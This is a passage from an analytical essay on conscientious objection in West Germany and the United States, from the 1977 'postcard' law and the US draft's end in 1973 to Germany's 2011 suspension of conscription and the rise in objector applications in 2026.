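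Willy Brandt's government, a coalition of Social Democrats and liberal Free Democrats, promised in 1969 to make the procedure less bureaucratic. But Helmut Schmidt, the defence minister, insisted on first making civilian service longer and less attractive. He hoped that the number of objectors would then fall rapidly and the problem with the hearings would go away.

In 1974 his successor, Georg Leber, proposed to suspend the hearings for men who applied before they were called up. A postcard declaring that the applicant was invoking his constitutional right would be enough. Soldiers and reservists would still face a hearing. Leber had two practical reasons to think the country could do without the other hearings. Because of high post-war birth rates, roughly 300,000 men would be available each year until 1985, which was 50,000 to 100,000 more than the armed forces (the Bundeswehr) needed.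 And the hearings had never filtered out many applicants, since the courts eventually recognised almost everyone who persisted. If the army ran short of men, the government would be able to restore the hearings by decree.

The opposition said the law meant the end of general conscription, and its leader, Helmut Kohl, coined the phrase "postcard pacifism". Parliament passed the law in 1976, but President Walter Scheel refused to sign it because the upper house had not consented. A revised version took effect on 1 August 1977.

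By mid-December, 45,000 men had declared themselves objectors, 230 percent more than in the same months of 1976. Applications for the whole year totaled 69,969. Kuhlmann and Lippert also report that the share of applicants who had attended a *Hauptschule*, the least academic kind of secondary school, rose from 22 to 33 percent while the law was in force, then fell to 16 percent in 1978. The share with the *Abitur* fell from 56 to 38 percent, then returned to 56 percent.

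Applying these shares to the totals suggests that about 15,000 men with a *Hauptschule* education applied under the postcard law, compared with about 3,000 in the same months of 1976. Applications from men with the *Abitur* only slightly more than doubled. The hearings had therefore discouraged the less educated most. Some of the new applicants may have had no serious objection and applied only because it had become easy. But conscience is unlikely to be so much rarer among people with less schooling, so the hearings had probably also kept away many sincere men who did not expect to argue well before a panel.

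Timing accounted for part of the surge. Men knew that the opposition had challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, so they had reason to apply while they could. In 1978, with the hearings restored, applications fell to 39,698, slightly below the 1976 level. If the postcard law had lasted, applications would probably have settled below the late 1977 pace of about 10,000 a month.

### The judgment of 1978

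The Constitutional Court suspended the law by an interim order on 7 December 1977. The Defence Ministry had told the judges to expect up to 140,000 objectors in 1978, and Leber had told the press he was alarmed by the numbers on the day the Court opened its hearing. In April 1978 the Court declared the law unconstitutional.

The Court's first reason was that the law let men choose freely between military and civilian service. In its view, the Basic Law made military service the rule and objection the exception, so only a man who had actually made a decision of conscience could refuse. If the state stopped checking, it would exempt men who had no right to refuse.

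The second reason was equity of service (*Wehrgerechtigkeit*), the principle that the burden of service should fall evenly on those liable to it. Civilian service had too few places for all the recognised objectors, so an objector was less likely to have to serve than a man who accepted the draft. The judges also considered civilian service easier than military service. The Court said parliament could lawfully drop the hearings if it provided many more civilian places, made the two kinds of service equally burdensome, and extended civilian service to at least 24 months.

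Many constitutional lawyers rejected this reasoning. An ordinary statute had introduced conscription in 1956, so they found it odd to treat conscription as a fundamental decision of the constitution that could limit an explicit basic right. Wilfried Berg argued that the appeal to equality compared groups the Basic Law had separated by exempting objectors from the duty soldiers performed. Judge Martin Hirsch, who dissented, thought that a shortage of civilian places was an administrative failure that did not invalidate the law.

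The critics had the better case on the first point. The second is harder to dismiss, because when refusing the draft usually means doing nothing, everyone has a reason to refuse, whether or not he has a conscientious objection. But the state could have solved that problem by creating more civilian service places instead of examining anyone's conscience.

Bernhard thinks the Court's official reasons concealed the real one. Shortly before the judgment, one of the judges told the government's lawyers in confidence that the Court had to start from the army's ability to function. The published judgment hardly mentions this. A single remark does not prove the whole panel's motive, but it fits the interim order, which openly relied on the risk that the army would lose a considerable part of its recruits.

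Objectors already in civilian service responded with the largest strikes in its history. The organisers counted 15,000 strikers and supporters in January 1978, and about 2,000 men stopped work in April. The authorities opened 1,500 disciplinary cases.

### The reform of 1984

Kohl became chancellor in 1982, and his government largely adopted the plan he had opposed. From January 1984, a man who applied before his call-up sent in a curriculum vitae, a personal statement of his reasons and a certificate of his criminal record. Lawyers at the Federal Office for Civilian Service checked that the file was complete, that the reasons were of the right kind, and that no known facts cast doubt on them. Soldiers, reservists and men who had already received their call-up still had to attend a hearing. These groups had previously made up 15 to 20 percent of applicants.

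In exchange, alternative service (*Zivildienst*) increased from 16 to 20 months, making it a third longer than military service. The federal government described the extra months as the new test of conscience, because a written statement alone could not convince the state that a man was sincere. Four states and 196 Social Democratic members of parliament challenged the extension under another article of the Basic Law, which bars alternative service from lasting longer than military service. The Constitutional Court upheld the extension in April 1985. Supporters justified the difference by pointing to soldiers' longer working hours and the reserve exercises after their service.

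The table shows annual applications before and after each change. The figures up to 1984 come from the government's report, except for the rounded 1976 figure, which comes from Bernhard. The figures from 1988 on come from Kuhlmann and Lippert.

| Year | Applications | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 5,963 | Hearings for everyone |
| 1968 | 11,952 | Student protests |
| 1973 | 35,192 | Hearings, growing backlog |
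| 1976 | about 41,000 | Last full year before the postcard law |
| 1977 | 69,969 | Postcard law from August |
| 1978 | 39,698 | Hearings restored |
| 1983 | 68,334 | Rush before the longer service |
| 1984 | 43,875 | Written procedure, 20 months' service |
| 1988 | 77,044 | Government planning 24 months |
| 1989 | 77,342 | Plan for 24 months dropped |
| 1990 | 74,569 | West only, smaller age group |

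Applications fell by 36 percent between 1983 and 1984, partly because many men had applied early to serve the shorter term, which was still available to anyone who applied before 1 July 1983. The fall is therefore not strong evidence that longer service deters people. The government reported that the 1984 figure was 26.6 percent below the 1982 figure, which implies about 59,800 applications in 1982. Applications averaged about 56,100 a year across 1983 and 1984, only 6 percent fewer than in 1982. In the first half of 1985, when the early rush should have mattered less, applications were 14 percent below those in the first half of 1982.

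The longer service thus seems to have reduced applications modestly for a few years. Its separate effect is impossible to measure, because most hearings were abolished at the same time, which should have encouraged men to apply. By 1988 applications had passed their 1977 peak. Some observers attributed the rise to fear of the planned extension of service to 24 months, but applications did not fall in 1989, after the government dropped the plan.

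The written check soon excluded hardly anyone. Recognition rates rose to about 80 percent in 1985, 96 percent by the end of 1987 and 99 percent by 1991. Kuhlmann and Lippert conclude that every young man could in practice choose freely between military and civilian service, which the Court had forbidden in 1978. The procedure also could no longer detect selective objectors.

### Räder's five phases

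Annual application totals mix men of many ages and jump whenever a deadline approaches. Räder (1994), in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung im neuen Deutschland*, avoided these problems by counting applications by applicants' year of birth. He covered men born from 1938 to 1971, excluding soldiers and reservists. He then used a statistical technique called gapping, which tests whether each value in a series differs from the previous one by more than chance would explain. The significant jumps suggested where to divide the series. Since men typically decided at about 20, adding 20 years to a birth year gives the approximate date of the corresponding events.

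He distinguished five phases:

| Birth years | Räder's phase | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1938–1947 | Deviance | 4,481 (1938) to 9,304 (1947) |
| 1948–1950 | Protagonists | Roughly doubled |
| 1951–1958 | Diffusion | 24,091 (1951) to 49,697 (1957) |
| 1959–1965 | Stabilisation | 52,810 (1959) to 63,825 (1965) |
| 1967 onwards | Social normality | Mass phenomenon |

Conscientious objectors were rare in West Germany at first. Those who applied around 1968 were mostly pupils and students, and other people still saw military service as part of a normal young man's life. Objection then spread more widely and eventually became an ordinary choice, no longer associated with a particular social group.

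The number of applications grew steadily. The postcard law raised it temporarily, with about 10,000 more applications from men born in 1958 than from those born in 1957, but the next cohorts returned to the earlier trend. Neither the hearings nor their abolition changed the long-run direction much. Räder argued that a lasting social change must have caused such regular growth. More young people were finishing academic schools, but he did not think this could explain the growth alone, and he suggested that Germans increasingly expected to plan their own lives.

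Räder's phases are less well supported than his counts. Gapping can locate a jump, but it cannot show that objectors were "deviant" before it and "protagonists" after it, so those labels are his interpretation. He also counted men rather than shares of each age group, and some of the growth must reflect the high post-war birth rates that Leber was relying on. But the percentage of men objecting also rose. Military planners had always thought it would be hard to fill the ranks if 10 percent of an age group objected, and men born in 1955 reached that level. Among men born in 1969, the share was 14.8 percent in the figures available by 1991, and it was certain to rise because men could still apply years after their medical examination.

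### How hospitals and care homes came to rely on objectors

The state had to find work for all these men. The number of civilian places doubled about every five years after 1971 and reached 98,416 at the end of 1988. Most were with the large welfare associations that run much of Germany's social care, including the Protestant Diakonisches Werk, the Catholic Caritas and the Red Cross. At the end of 1987, about 61 percent of the men helped with nursing and personal care. Another 10 percent worked in ambulance and rescue services, and 6 percent looked after individual people with severe disabilities. According to one estimate from the early 1980s, objectors working in hospitals made up about a tenth of all auxiliary health workers.

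In the late 1980s, a professional ambulance worker cost an employer about 55,000 marks a year, while an objector cost less than a tenth of that because the state paid his wages. Two independent studies calculated a net gain of 33,000 marks per objector in 1987, or about 2.3 billion marks in total. Three-quarters of the gain went to the welfare associations and their members.

The rules barred employers from replacing paid staff with objectors, but an employer could usually satisfy the authorities by showing that it had advertised a job and found nobody suitable. But some of the work was new. Meals on wheels and individual care for severely disabled people expanded greatly after 1984, and the federal office maintained that no one would have paid for these services at normal wages. Church groups that supported objectors complained that the state was exploiting the objectors, and that men with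 only a short training course were doing work that required a qualified nurse. At a parliamentary hearing, one parent said that their son, who worked in a nursing home, had seen more than one resident die in an average month.

This reliance changed the state's interest in the number of objectors. In the 1970s, ministers treated every additional objector as a loss to national defence. By 1991, Kuhlmann and Lippert thought the social care system could not manage without large numbers of them. They called the official belief that every objector genuinely acted from conscience a convenient fiction, which politicians tolerated partly because care homes needed staff.

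The public's opinion of objectors improved over the same period. In 1985, for the first time, more people judged them positively (39 percent) than negatively (33 percent), and by 1988 the figures were 43 and 27 percent. The share of the public that credited objectors with religious or humanitarian motives rose from 55 percent in 1980 to 80 percent in 1988. The objectors' useful, visible work is a plausible reason, since many families knew an objector who had cared for a relative. But the bitter debate over new American missiles in the early 1980s had also made military service less popular, and the surveys cannot separate the two causes.

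### The youth survey of 1992

Räder also analysed a survey that the SINUS institute carried out for the Defence Ministry in summer 1992. It covered men born between 1974 and 1976, who were about to face the draft.

| Intention | West (1,541 men) | East (508 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Had applied or would apply as an objector | 30.6% | 18.1% |
| Unsure whether to object or serve | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Would do military service | 35.0% | 45.1% |
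| Considering or decided on volunteering | 13.8% | 17.9% |

In the West, 51.2 percent of the young men surveyed had decided on objection or were considering it, compared with an average of 31.5 percent in similar surveys during the 1980s. Two-fifths of the 51.2 percent were still undecided, so the figure does not mean that most young western men were objectors.

Having friends who objected was a strong predictor of intending to object. In the East, 38 percent of men with such friends intended to object, compared with 8 percent of the others. In the West, where two-thirds of young men had objectors among their friends, the difference was about 13 percentage points. Politics mattered as well. Among western men who had the *Abitur*, supported the Greens and had objector friends, 91 percent leaned towards objection. The link with friendship may partly reflect young men choosing friends who think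 as they do. But friends would also have shown one another how to apply and that nothing bad came of it, which would help explain why growth in objection led to further growth.

The survey asked potential objectors whether they would still object under harsher conditions, such as a working week of 50 to 60 hours or full-time care of a bedridden patient. About two-thirds of the westerners who had decided to object remained sure or very sure. Those who wavered were mostly men who had not yet decided whether to object, and Räder compared some of them to free riders.

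He also identified a new type of objector, who did not oppose armies in themselves but saw defence as a necessary service, like the post, that volunteers should provide. More than a third of committed western objectors thought the Bundeswehr should defend other NATO countries, but they would not take part themselves. Such men would have struggled to satisfy the 1956 law, which required objectors to reject every use of weapons.

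### When did objectors outnumber recruits?

Before reunification in October 1990, recruits outnumbered objectors in West Germany, whether one counts applications, recognitions or men starting civilian service. Leber's estimates of 1974 imply that the army needed 200,000 to 250,000 conscripts a year, whereas applications to object peaked at 77,342 in 1989. Even if the army's needs had halved by then, it would still have taken more men than applied to object. Recognitions rose briefly after 1984 as officials cleared a backlog of 101,000 men, but even if officials had recognised all of them and every new applicant in a single year, the total would have been below 150,000. Fewer still started civilian service. About 97,000 places were filled at the end of 1989, which, with a 20-month term, implies that roughly 58,000 men started each year.

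Applications rose sharply just after reunification. The figures in the Bundesregierung's *Entwicklung der Kriegsdienstverweigerungszahlen* (1994), an answer to a parliamentary question, add up to 131,898 applications in western Germany in 1991, compared with about 74,500 the year before. The Gulf War explains much of the increase. In January 1991 alone, 22,197 men applied, of whom 9,256 were reservists and 994 were serving soldiers. Applications from men born in 1962 or earlier, who were mostly too old for a first call-up, quadrupled to about 11,600 in 1991, then fell to 1,100 in 1992. Many of the 1991 applicants had already been recruited in earlier years or were serving, so comparing their total with that year's recruits would be misleading.

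The figures for 1993 are more typical. The civilian service office received 108,398 applications, recognised 100,568 applicants and rejected 5,528. It returned most of the remaining applications to the Bundeswehr because they were outside its responsibility. The committees that heard soldiers, reservists and men already called up recognised another 18,334 and rejected 2,439, bringing total recognitions to 118,902. The federal government counted 130,041 applications in all, including 27,460 from the East.

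The government's answer gives no number of recruits for 1993, but a rough calculation shows how few there must have been for objectors to outnumber them. Military service had lasted 12 months since 1990, so the army's yearly intake of conscripts roughly equalled the number serving at any time. In the force of 370,000 that the government was planning, applications would have exceeded the intake only if conscripts made up less than about 35 percent of the troops, and recognitions only if they made up less than about 32 percent. The intake would have had to be smaller still for men starting civilian service to outnumber it, because some recognised objectors never served.

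Objectors cannot have outnumbered recruits before 1991, and these figures are not enough to show that they did by 1993. Applications stayed well above 100,000 a year in the 1990s, according to Bernhard, while the army was shrinking. That made it more likely that objectors came to outnumber recruits in the years before Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Applications probably passed the number of recruits first, and the number of men starting civilian service passed it last.

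## Did objectors end conscription?

The United States and Germany both stopped conscripting after mass objection, but their governments gave other reasons for doing so, and the dates mostly support those reasons. The United States stopped drafting in 1973, a year after objector exemptions first outnumbered inductions. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, more than forty years after objection there began to grow.

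### Raley's case

Raley argues that the Supreme Court's rulings on objectors caused the American draft to collapse. He reasonably asks why the draft broke down over Vietnam, since the usual explanation, that the war was brutal and unpopular, could also apply to earlier wars. More American soldiers died in a year and a half of the First World War than in two decades in Vietnam, and earlier drafts had also met fierce resistance. The Civil War draft set off riots in New York, and Raley cites a historian who found that more men evaded the draft of 1917–18 than the army conscripted. (The historian's figure would be at least nine times the 300,000 non-registrants that 1914-1918-online reports.)

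Raley argues that *Seeger* and *Welsh* had opened the exemption to almost anyone who opposed war. Claims and appeals then piled up faster than draft boards could handle them, and failed prosecutions greatly weakened the threat of prison. The draft ended soon after exemptions overtook inductions in 1972. Raley also suggests that the rulings may have hastened the American withdrawal from Vietnam.

Raley concludes that if the United States ever restores the draft, it will have to abolish the exemption. Part of his reason is practical. Curtis Tarr, who ran Selective Service in the early 1970s, doubted that even boards of professionals could tell which applicants met the Court's standard, and did not expect the task to get easier. Raley also thinks the exemption was unconstitutional from the start because it favoured religious objectors. If he is right, Congress cannot go back to exempting only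 a few churches and must choose between a broad exemption and none.

Raley shows that objection made the draft slower and more expensive to run, but he cites no draft call that the boards failed to fill because too many men had won exemptions. Much of his evidence about the overload comes from Robert Seeley, who directed an objectors' organisation and had a motive to believe that its work had mattered.

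### The campaign against the draft before *Seeger*

People were already campaigning to end the draft before the Court widened the exemption. Singleton (2014), in *Slaves or Mercenaries*, follows the campaign through the economist Milton Friedman's career. In 1962 Friedman argued that the government should hire soldiers at whatever wage would attract enough of them. In September 1964 Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, promised to end the draft "altogether, and as soon as possible". President Lyndon Johnson weakened the promise's appeal by having the Pentagon study what a volunteer force would cost. In the study, finished in 1965, the Pentagon estimated that it would add about $5.5 billion a year to the budget, but the administration did not release the study for a year.

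These ideas had little popular support at first. Selective Service called only 76,000 men in 1962, and hardly anyone in Congress objected when the draft law came up for renewal in March 1963. Goldwater lost the 1964 election heavily. The draft became a national issue only after 1965. For those years, the dates are less helpful in separating the effect of objectors from that of the war, because *Seeger* and the war's escalation came within months of each other, and draft calls, protests and objector claims all rose together.

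Many of the protests that Singleton describes concerned who had to serve. In May 1966 about 350 students occupied the University of Chicago's administration building for three days, after Selective Service announced it would use class rank and test scores to decide which students to defer. That December the university held a conference on the draft, where Friedman and Richard Flacks, a founder of the radical group Students for a Democratic Society, presented papers in favour of a volunteer force. They agreed on little else, and Friedman kept the coalition together partly by no longer presenting the volunteer army as a free-market policy.

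In his 1968 presidential campaign, Richard Nixon argued that the draft "arbitrarily selects some and not others" and that the only way to stop the unfairness was to stop using the system (reprinted in RAND's *50 Years Without the Draft*, 2023). He was concerned about the men who were drafted while others escaped. Those who escaped included objectors, but also students, fathers and men whose doctors helped them get medical exemptions.

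### What the Gates Commission argued

In March 1969 Nixon appointed a commission under Thomas Gates, a former defence secretary, to draw up a plan for "eliminating conscription". Officially, it was also to judge whether a volunteer force was feasible, but *Building an All-Volunteer Force*, a chapter of official history from the U.S. Department of Defense, says its real task was to plan how to create one. Its report is therefore more useful as evidence of the administration's reasons than as the findings of an open inquiry.

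The President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970), usually called the Gates Commission, treated the draft as a hidden tax. If a man would enlist for $8,000 a year and the army drafts him for less, he loses the difference, as if the government had paid him in full and then taxed part of it back. If an equally good soldier would have enlisted for $6,000, the country also wastes $2,000 by drafting the first man instead.

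The Commission estimated the tax on draftees, and on men who enlisted only to avoid the draft, at $2 billion a year. Of this, $1.5 billion was the gap between their military pay and what they could have earned as civilians. The other $500 million was the extra pay they would have needed to volunteer. The tax averaged $3,600 a man, or 48 percent of his potential civilian income. Other men spent money and years avoiding the draft, such as by staying in college or taking jobs that carried a deferment. The Commission put these costs at about $3 billion, although it admitted that its evidence was indirect. By its estimates, the public gave up $2.50 for every dollar of hidden tax the draft collected.

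The Commission also argued that the country could do without draftees. About 250,000 of the men enlisting each year would have done so without a draft, and a volunteer force of 2.5 million would need at most 325,000 recruits a year, because volunteers stay longer than conscripts. The army therefore had to attract about 75,000 more men a year from 1.5 million eligible nineteen-year-olds. The Commission proposed to attract them mainly by raising basic pay in the first two years of service from $180 to $315 a month. It recommended a volunteer force by July 1971, with a standby draft that Congress could activate in an emergency.

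The report treats conscientious objection as one of the draft's many problems. The Commission wrote that decisions about who qualified as an objector were "inherently difficult to make" and harmed both the boards and the applicants. A volunteer force would avoid the problem altogether. In these passages, the Commission worried about how hard the claims were to judge, and did not suggest that their number was overwhelming the draft.

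### Why Vietnam was different

Rostker (2006), in *The Evolution of the All-Volunteer Force*, gives five reasons for the end of the American draft, and objectors are not among them. The number of young men had so outgrown the Army's needs that service was no longer universal. A volunteer force had become affordable. Conservatives and libertarians objected to compulsion, while liberals objected that the burden fell on the poor. The war was unpopular. Finally, the Army no longer trusted the draft, because draftees in Vietnam were causing more and more discipline problems.

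The first of these reasons answers Raley's question better than the exemption does. The Second World War draft supplied 61 percent of the 16.5 million men who served, according to the Gates Commission, which called it the first genuinely popular American draft. Draftees made up only 25 percent of those who served during the Vietnam War up to 1970. The Commission expected a peacetime draft to force only about 8 percent of each year's nineteen-year-olds to serve, including those who enlisted to avoid the draft. Americans had accepted conscription when most families shared it. The First World War draft was less equal, but it lasted only about eighteen months.

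Objection did add to the unfairness, since a man with a good counsellor was more likely to win an exemption. The U.S. Department of Defense cites a post-war study which found that men with the means or knowledge to challenge the system had a 90 percent chance of avoiding induction. But objectors were a small part of this group. By Singleton's figures, more than 1.3 million men had deferments as fathers in 1962, before the war escalated, and over 430,000 had them for education or work. Together, that is more than 25 times the roughly 65,000 objector exemptions of 1972. If exemptions discredited the draft, ordinary deferments must have been the main cause.

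Rostker's last reason needs qualifying. The Army may have lost confidence in draftees, but many of its leaders did not want volunteers either. General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff, told a Pentagon meeting in May 1973 that many officers and senior sergeants thought the volunteer force was "a bunch of crap". Roger Kelley, an assistant defence secretary, later accused its opponents of sabotage. He did not name the Army, but it had just tightened its recruitment standards and then missed its targets by wide margins. The pressure to end the draft therefore came mostly from politicians, economists and the public.

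Rostker, who wrote this history, once directed the Selective Service System and held senior manpower posts in the military departments. He also wrote RAND's 2023 commentary, so the two sources are not independent. Officials who built the volunteer force may prefer to remember a planned reform rather than a collapse. But the Commission's report, written before the outcome was known, supports most of Rostker's list.

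### What the American dates rule out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1962 | Friedman calls for a volunteer army |
| September 1964 | Goldwater promises to end the draft |
| March 1965 | The Court decides *Seeger* |
| 1965 | Johnson escalates the war |
| 1968 | Nixon campaigns against the draft |
| March 1969 | Nixon appoints the Gates Commission |
| February 1970 | The Commission recommends a volunteer force by July 1971 |
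| June 1970 | The Court decides *Welsh* |
| September 1971 | Nixon signs a law to end the draft after a two-year extension |
| 27 January 1973 | Defence Secretary Melvin Laird announces the end of the draft |
| 1 July 1973 | The power to induct men lapses |

*Welsh* came too late to have caused the decision to seek an end to the draft. Nixon had set that goal at least fifteen months before the ruling, and the Commission had reported four months before it. The idea did not originate with *Seeger* either, because Friedman and Goldwater had already proposed it. But *Seeger* could have helped Nixon's campaign against the draft in 1968 by adding to the disputes that made the system look arbitrary. The dates alone are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the war.

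The timetable shows little sign that objectors hastened the end of the draft once Nixon had decided on it. The Commission wanted an all-volunteer force by July 1971, but the draft lasted until 1973. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Laird asked for more time because the defence budget was tight and he needed flexibility while the war continued. He aimed to stop draft calls by June 1973, the end of the fiscal year. He announced the end five months early, when the war was winding down and recruitment looked good. From July 1972 to January 1973, the Army met 95.6 percent of its recruiting goal. So if objectors hastened the end of the draft after 1970, they probably did so by months rather than years.

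Officials also acted as if the draft still worked. Congress extended the power to induct men in 1971, more than a year after *Welsh*. At the meeting in May 1973, the head of the Navy, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, asked whether it was too late to seek standby draft authority and warned that the services would regret not having it. He would have had little reason to want that authority if he thought objectors had destroyed the draft.

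Elliot Richardson, who succeeded Laird, had considered the same question in February. He gave Nixon three options: let Congress review the draft power annually, renew it for the reserves and medical services, or let it lapse. He recommended the last. He argued that an extension would suggest the volunteer force was failing, and that the services would not work hard at recruiting while they could fall back on the draft. He also thought Congress would not pass special pay for volunteers if the administration seemed to want both systems. Neither objectors nor overloaded draft boards appear among his reasons in the Department's account.

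The most striking figure in Raley's favour is the 131 exemptions per 100 inductions in 1972. Most of the rise in this ratio since 1966 came from falling inductions, as the war wound down and Laird reduced draft calls. The figure is therefore partly a consequence of the decision to end the draft, though Raley treats it as a sign that objectors were bringing the draft down.

Objectors may have made the draft harder to bring back. The Pentagon thought in 1973 that Congress was unlikely to extend the power to induct without a political fight, and the memory of overloaded draft boards and failed prosecutions may have been one reason. Records of the 1971 and 1973 congressional debates would be the best place to look for such an effect, but Raley does not use them in his account of the draft's final years.

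### Germany's decision of 2010 and 2011

The German decision resulted from a dispute over the length of service and a shortage of money. In October 2009 the Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, who wanted to suspend conscription. They compromised by cutting military service from nine months to six. In June 2010, after the financial crisis, the government agreed to save about €80 billion by 2014, including more than €8 billion from the defence ministry.

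Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the defence minister, belonged to the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, which had long defended conscription. In the summer of 2010 he nevertheless proposed a much smaller army without conscripts. The two parties accepted the idea that autumn, and the cabinet approved it in December. On 24 March 2011, three weeks after zu Guttenberg resigned over plagiarism in his doctoral thesis, parliament voted to suspend conscription from 1 July. The new army was to have at most 185,000 soldiers, down from about 250,000.

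The reasons reinforced one another. A smaller army needed fewer conscripts, so by then well under a fifth of each age group was doing military service, which made the call-up hard to defend as fair. Cutting the term to six months let the army call up more men for the same number of places, but it left little time to use recruits after professional soldiers had trained them. That made conscripts a poor use of money when the ministry had to make savings.

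If mass objection alone could end conscription, it should have done so much earlier. Applications had passed 27,000 in 1971 and reached 130,041 in 1993. The usual figure for 2010 is 87,590 objections, about a third lower than in 1993. The two counts may not cover exactly the same stage of the procedure, and some men must have chosen not to apply in late 2010 because they expected suspension. Still, the government did not act at a peak of objection, and its case for suspension did not depend on objectors.

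Objectors may have had an indirect influence. By 2010 several generations of German men had been able to choose civilian work instead of the army, and many voters no longer saw military service as every man's duty. This would have made it easier for politicians to accept suspending conscription. But the same attitude had existed since at least the early 1990s, so it cannot explain why they acted in 2010.

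### Why conscription lasted so long

German conscription survived mass objection largely because the army could spare the men. Large birth cohorts gave it more recruits than it needed during the Cold War, and after reunification the army shrank faster than the supply of recruits. Tens of thousands of men a year could therefore object without leaving posts empty. Objectors could even make the system look fairer, since men who spent their term working in hospitals were also serving.

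Germany recognised 118,902 objectors in 1993 and continued to call men up for another eighteen years. It did so by giving objectors a substitute duty and paying for enough places. This weakens Raley's conclusion that a future American draft would have to abolish the exemption. However, Germany was conscripting in peacetime, when neither soldiers nor objectors ran much risk of dying, so its record does not show that a broad exemption would work in a war where the army needed most of the available men.

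The need for objectors' labour may also have kept conscription alive. By law, civilian service existed only as a substitute for military service, so suspending the draft meant suspending civilian service too. Hospitals and care homes that relied on objectors therefore had a reason to support the draft, and a defence minister who wanted a professional army would have had to find the welfare associations another source of labour.

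On the day conscription ended in 2011, the government opened a Federal Volunteer Service with up to 35,000 publicly funded places, for women and older people as well as young men. This suggests that civilian service was important. But the switch also shows that dependence on objectors' work was not enough to save conscription once ministers wanted to end it. The cut in service to six months had already made objectors less useful, because care homes had barely trained them before they left.

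Alternative service thus probably helped to prolong conscription, but it is hard to say by how much. Many Christian Democrats also valued conscription because it tied the army to society and brought in young men who later enlisted as professionals. To show that the care homes were decisive, one would need evidence that a government was ready to suspend the draft but held back because of them.

### What suspension left in place

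Germany suspended conscription without abolishing it. The Basic Law still allows the state to require men to serve from the age of eighteen, and the conscription law was not repealed and would apply again in a state of defence. The right to refuse also remained. According to the responsible federal agency, anyone may still claim it, whether or not the state is calling people up (Süddeutsche Zeitung, 2026).

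Few German men applied for conscientious objector status in the first years after conscription was suspended in 2011. Applications fell from 87,590 in 2010 to 4,348 in 2011, according to Berliner Zeitung (2026). Another count for 2011 gives 5,177, but the drop is about 95 percent on either figure. In 2012 there were only 370 applications. Most applicants had evidently applied because they expected a call-up, not simply because they objected. Many of the men who didn't apply after the suspension may have been just as opposed to killing, but they no longer needed to prove it.

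### The 2026 law and the new objectors

Germany's new military service law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state now writes to everyone shortly after their eighteenth birthday and asks whether they would consider serving. Only men have to answer. The law also makes a medical examination compulsory for men born in 2008 or later, but service remains voluntary. If recruitment falls below the law's targets, parliament can vote on a "needs-based" conscription (*Bedarfswehrpflicht*).

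Germany's Federal Office for Family and Civil Society Functions decides on objectors' applications. Applications had been rising since 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the end of August 2026, the office had received 12,102 for the year, three times as many as in all of 2025. The latest total, in Berliner Zeitung's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026), is 16,869 by the end of October, which means 4,767 arrived in September and October.

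| Period | Applications received |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 951 |
| 2023 | 1,079 |
| 2024 | 2,249 |
| 2025 | 3,879 |
| January–March 2026 | 2,656 |
| April–June 2026 | 3,206 |
| July 2026 | 2,440 |
| August 2026 | 3,800 |
| September 2026 | 2,875 |
| October 2026 | 1,892 |

Applications peaked in August and had halved by October. The law cannot fully explain this pattern, because it had been in force since January and the letters go out all year. Publicity probably contributed. The federal office complained of false information on social media about how to apply, and it was returning many misdirected applications unprocessed because their contents could not qualify. The new total, which taz's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026) called a record, is a record only for the years since conscription was suspended. Even in August, applications were at about half the monthly average for 2010.

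Official figures differ on how large the increase was. In answer to a parliamentary question, the government gave 7,691 applications for 2025, almost twice the federal office's number. For the first nine months of 2026 it gave 12,984, about 2,000 fewer than the federal office. The monthly rate in those nine months was about five times that of 2025 on the office's figures, but slightly more than double on the government's. Berliner Zeitung attributes part of the difference to the army and the federal office recording applications at different stages. That would explain a delay between the two counts, but it does not obviously explain why the government's count was higher in 2025 and lower in 2026. Reuters' *SPD-Fraktionsvize Möller hält Wehrpflicht-Debatte vorerst für beendet* (2026) also gives 3,879 as the total for January to October 2025, while the other reports give it for the full year.

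These figures are for applications and do not show how many people the state has recognised as objectors. The 2026 totals come without a recognition rate. A decision takes between five weeks and six months, according to the objectors' association DFG-VK, so many people who applied in the summer would still have been waiting in November. A headline in Berliner Zeitung refers to more and more rejections, which would be expected when applications multiply, even if officials are no stricter than before.

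The army's personnel office had counted 14,551 applications by the end of September, of which 13,132 came from people who had never served, 1,282 from reservists and 137 from serving soldiers. DFG-VK attributes the increase among reservists to a planned law. Reuters reports that under this law, reservists could no longer object to being released from work when the army calls them up for exercises. But 781 recognised objectors withdrew their declarations in 2024, up from 304 in 2021, which Berliner Zeitung links to the war in Ukraine.

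### The debate about compulsory call-up

German politicians are debating whether to bring back conscription, and so far they have focused on the number of volunteers. Germany wants 260,000 active soldiers by 2035 and has just under 190,000. In ZDFheute's *Wehrpflicht*, Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, pointed out that the current number was the highest in 13 years. He argued that if growth continued, nobody would need to discuss conscription. On 13 November 2026 Siemtje Möller, a deputy leader of his party in parliament, told reporters that the debate was over for the time being. She said recruitment was just above the range that the law requires.

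The Christian Democrats, who govern with them, disagree. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Doch Wehrpflicht?* reports that Norbert Röttgen called the minister's remarks premature and compared the progress so far to the first five kilometres of a marathon. Thomas Röwekamp, who chairs the parliamentary defence committee, wants the country to debate conscription now and return to it if too few people volunteer. Neither side treats the rise in objection as a reason for or against a draft. Pistorius expressed sympathy, though, for the school pupils who had demonstrated against conscription, who numbered more than 45,000 by ZDFheute's count. Protest on that scale may influence politicians more than applications for objector status do.

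### A verdict for each country

In the United States, objectors did not cause the decision to end the draft. This is close to certain for the claims that followed *Welsh*, because Nixon had already committed himself to ending it. It is likely for those that followed *Seeger*, because they grew alongside an unpopular war and a draft that most men could avoid in other ways. Objectors did make the last years of the draft more expensive and more contentious. They may also have contributed to Congress letting it lapse in 1973, but the evidence is thin.

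German conscription would very likely have ended at about the same time with far fewer objectors. The government had lived with mass objection for four decades and suspended conscription when it needed a smaller and cheaper army. Through their civilian service, objectors probably did more to prolong conscription than to end it. That conclusion is only moderately secure, because it is inferred from what the welfare associations stood to lose, not from any record of ministers delaying suspension for their sake.

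## Can a state keep objection rare by making it costly?

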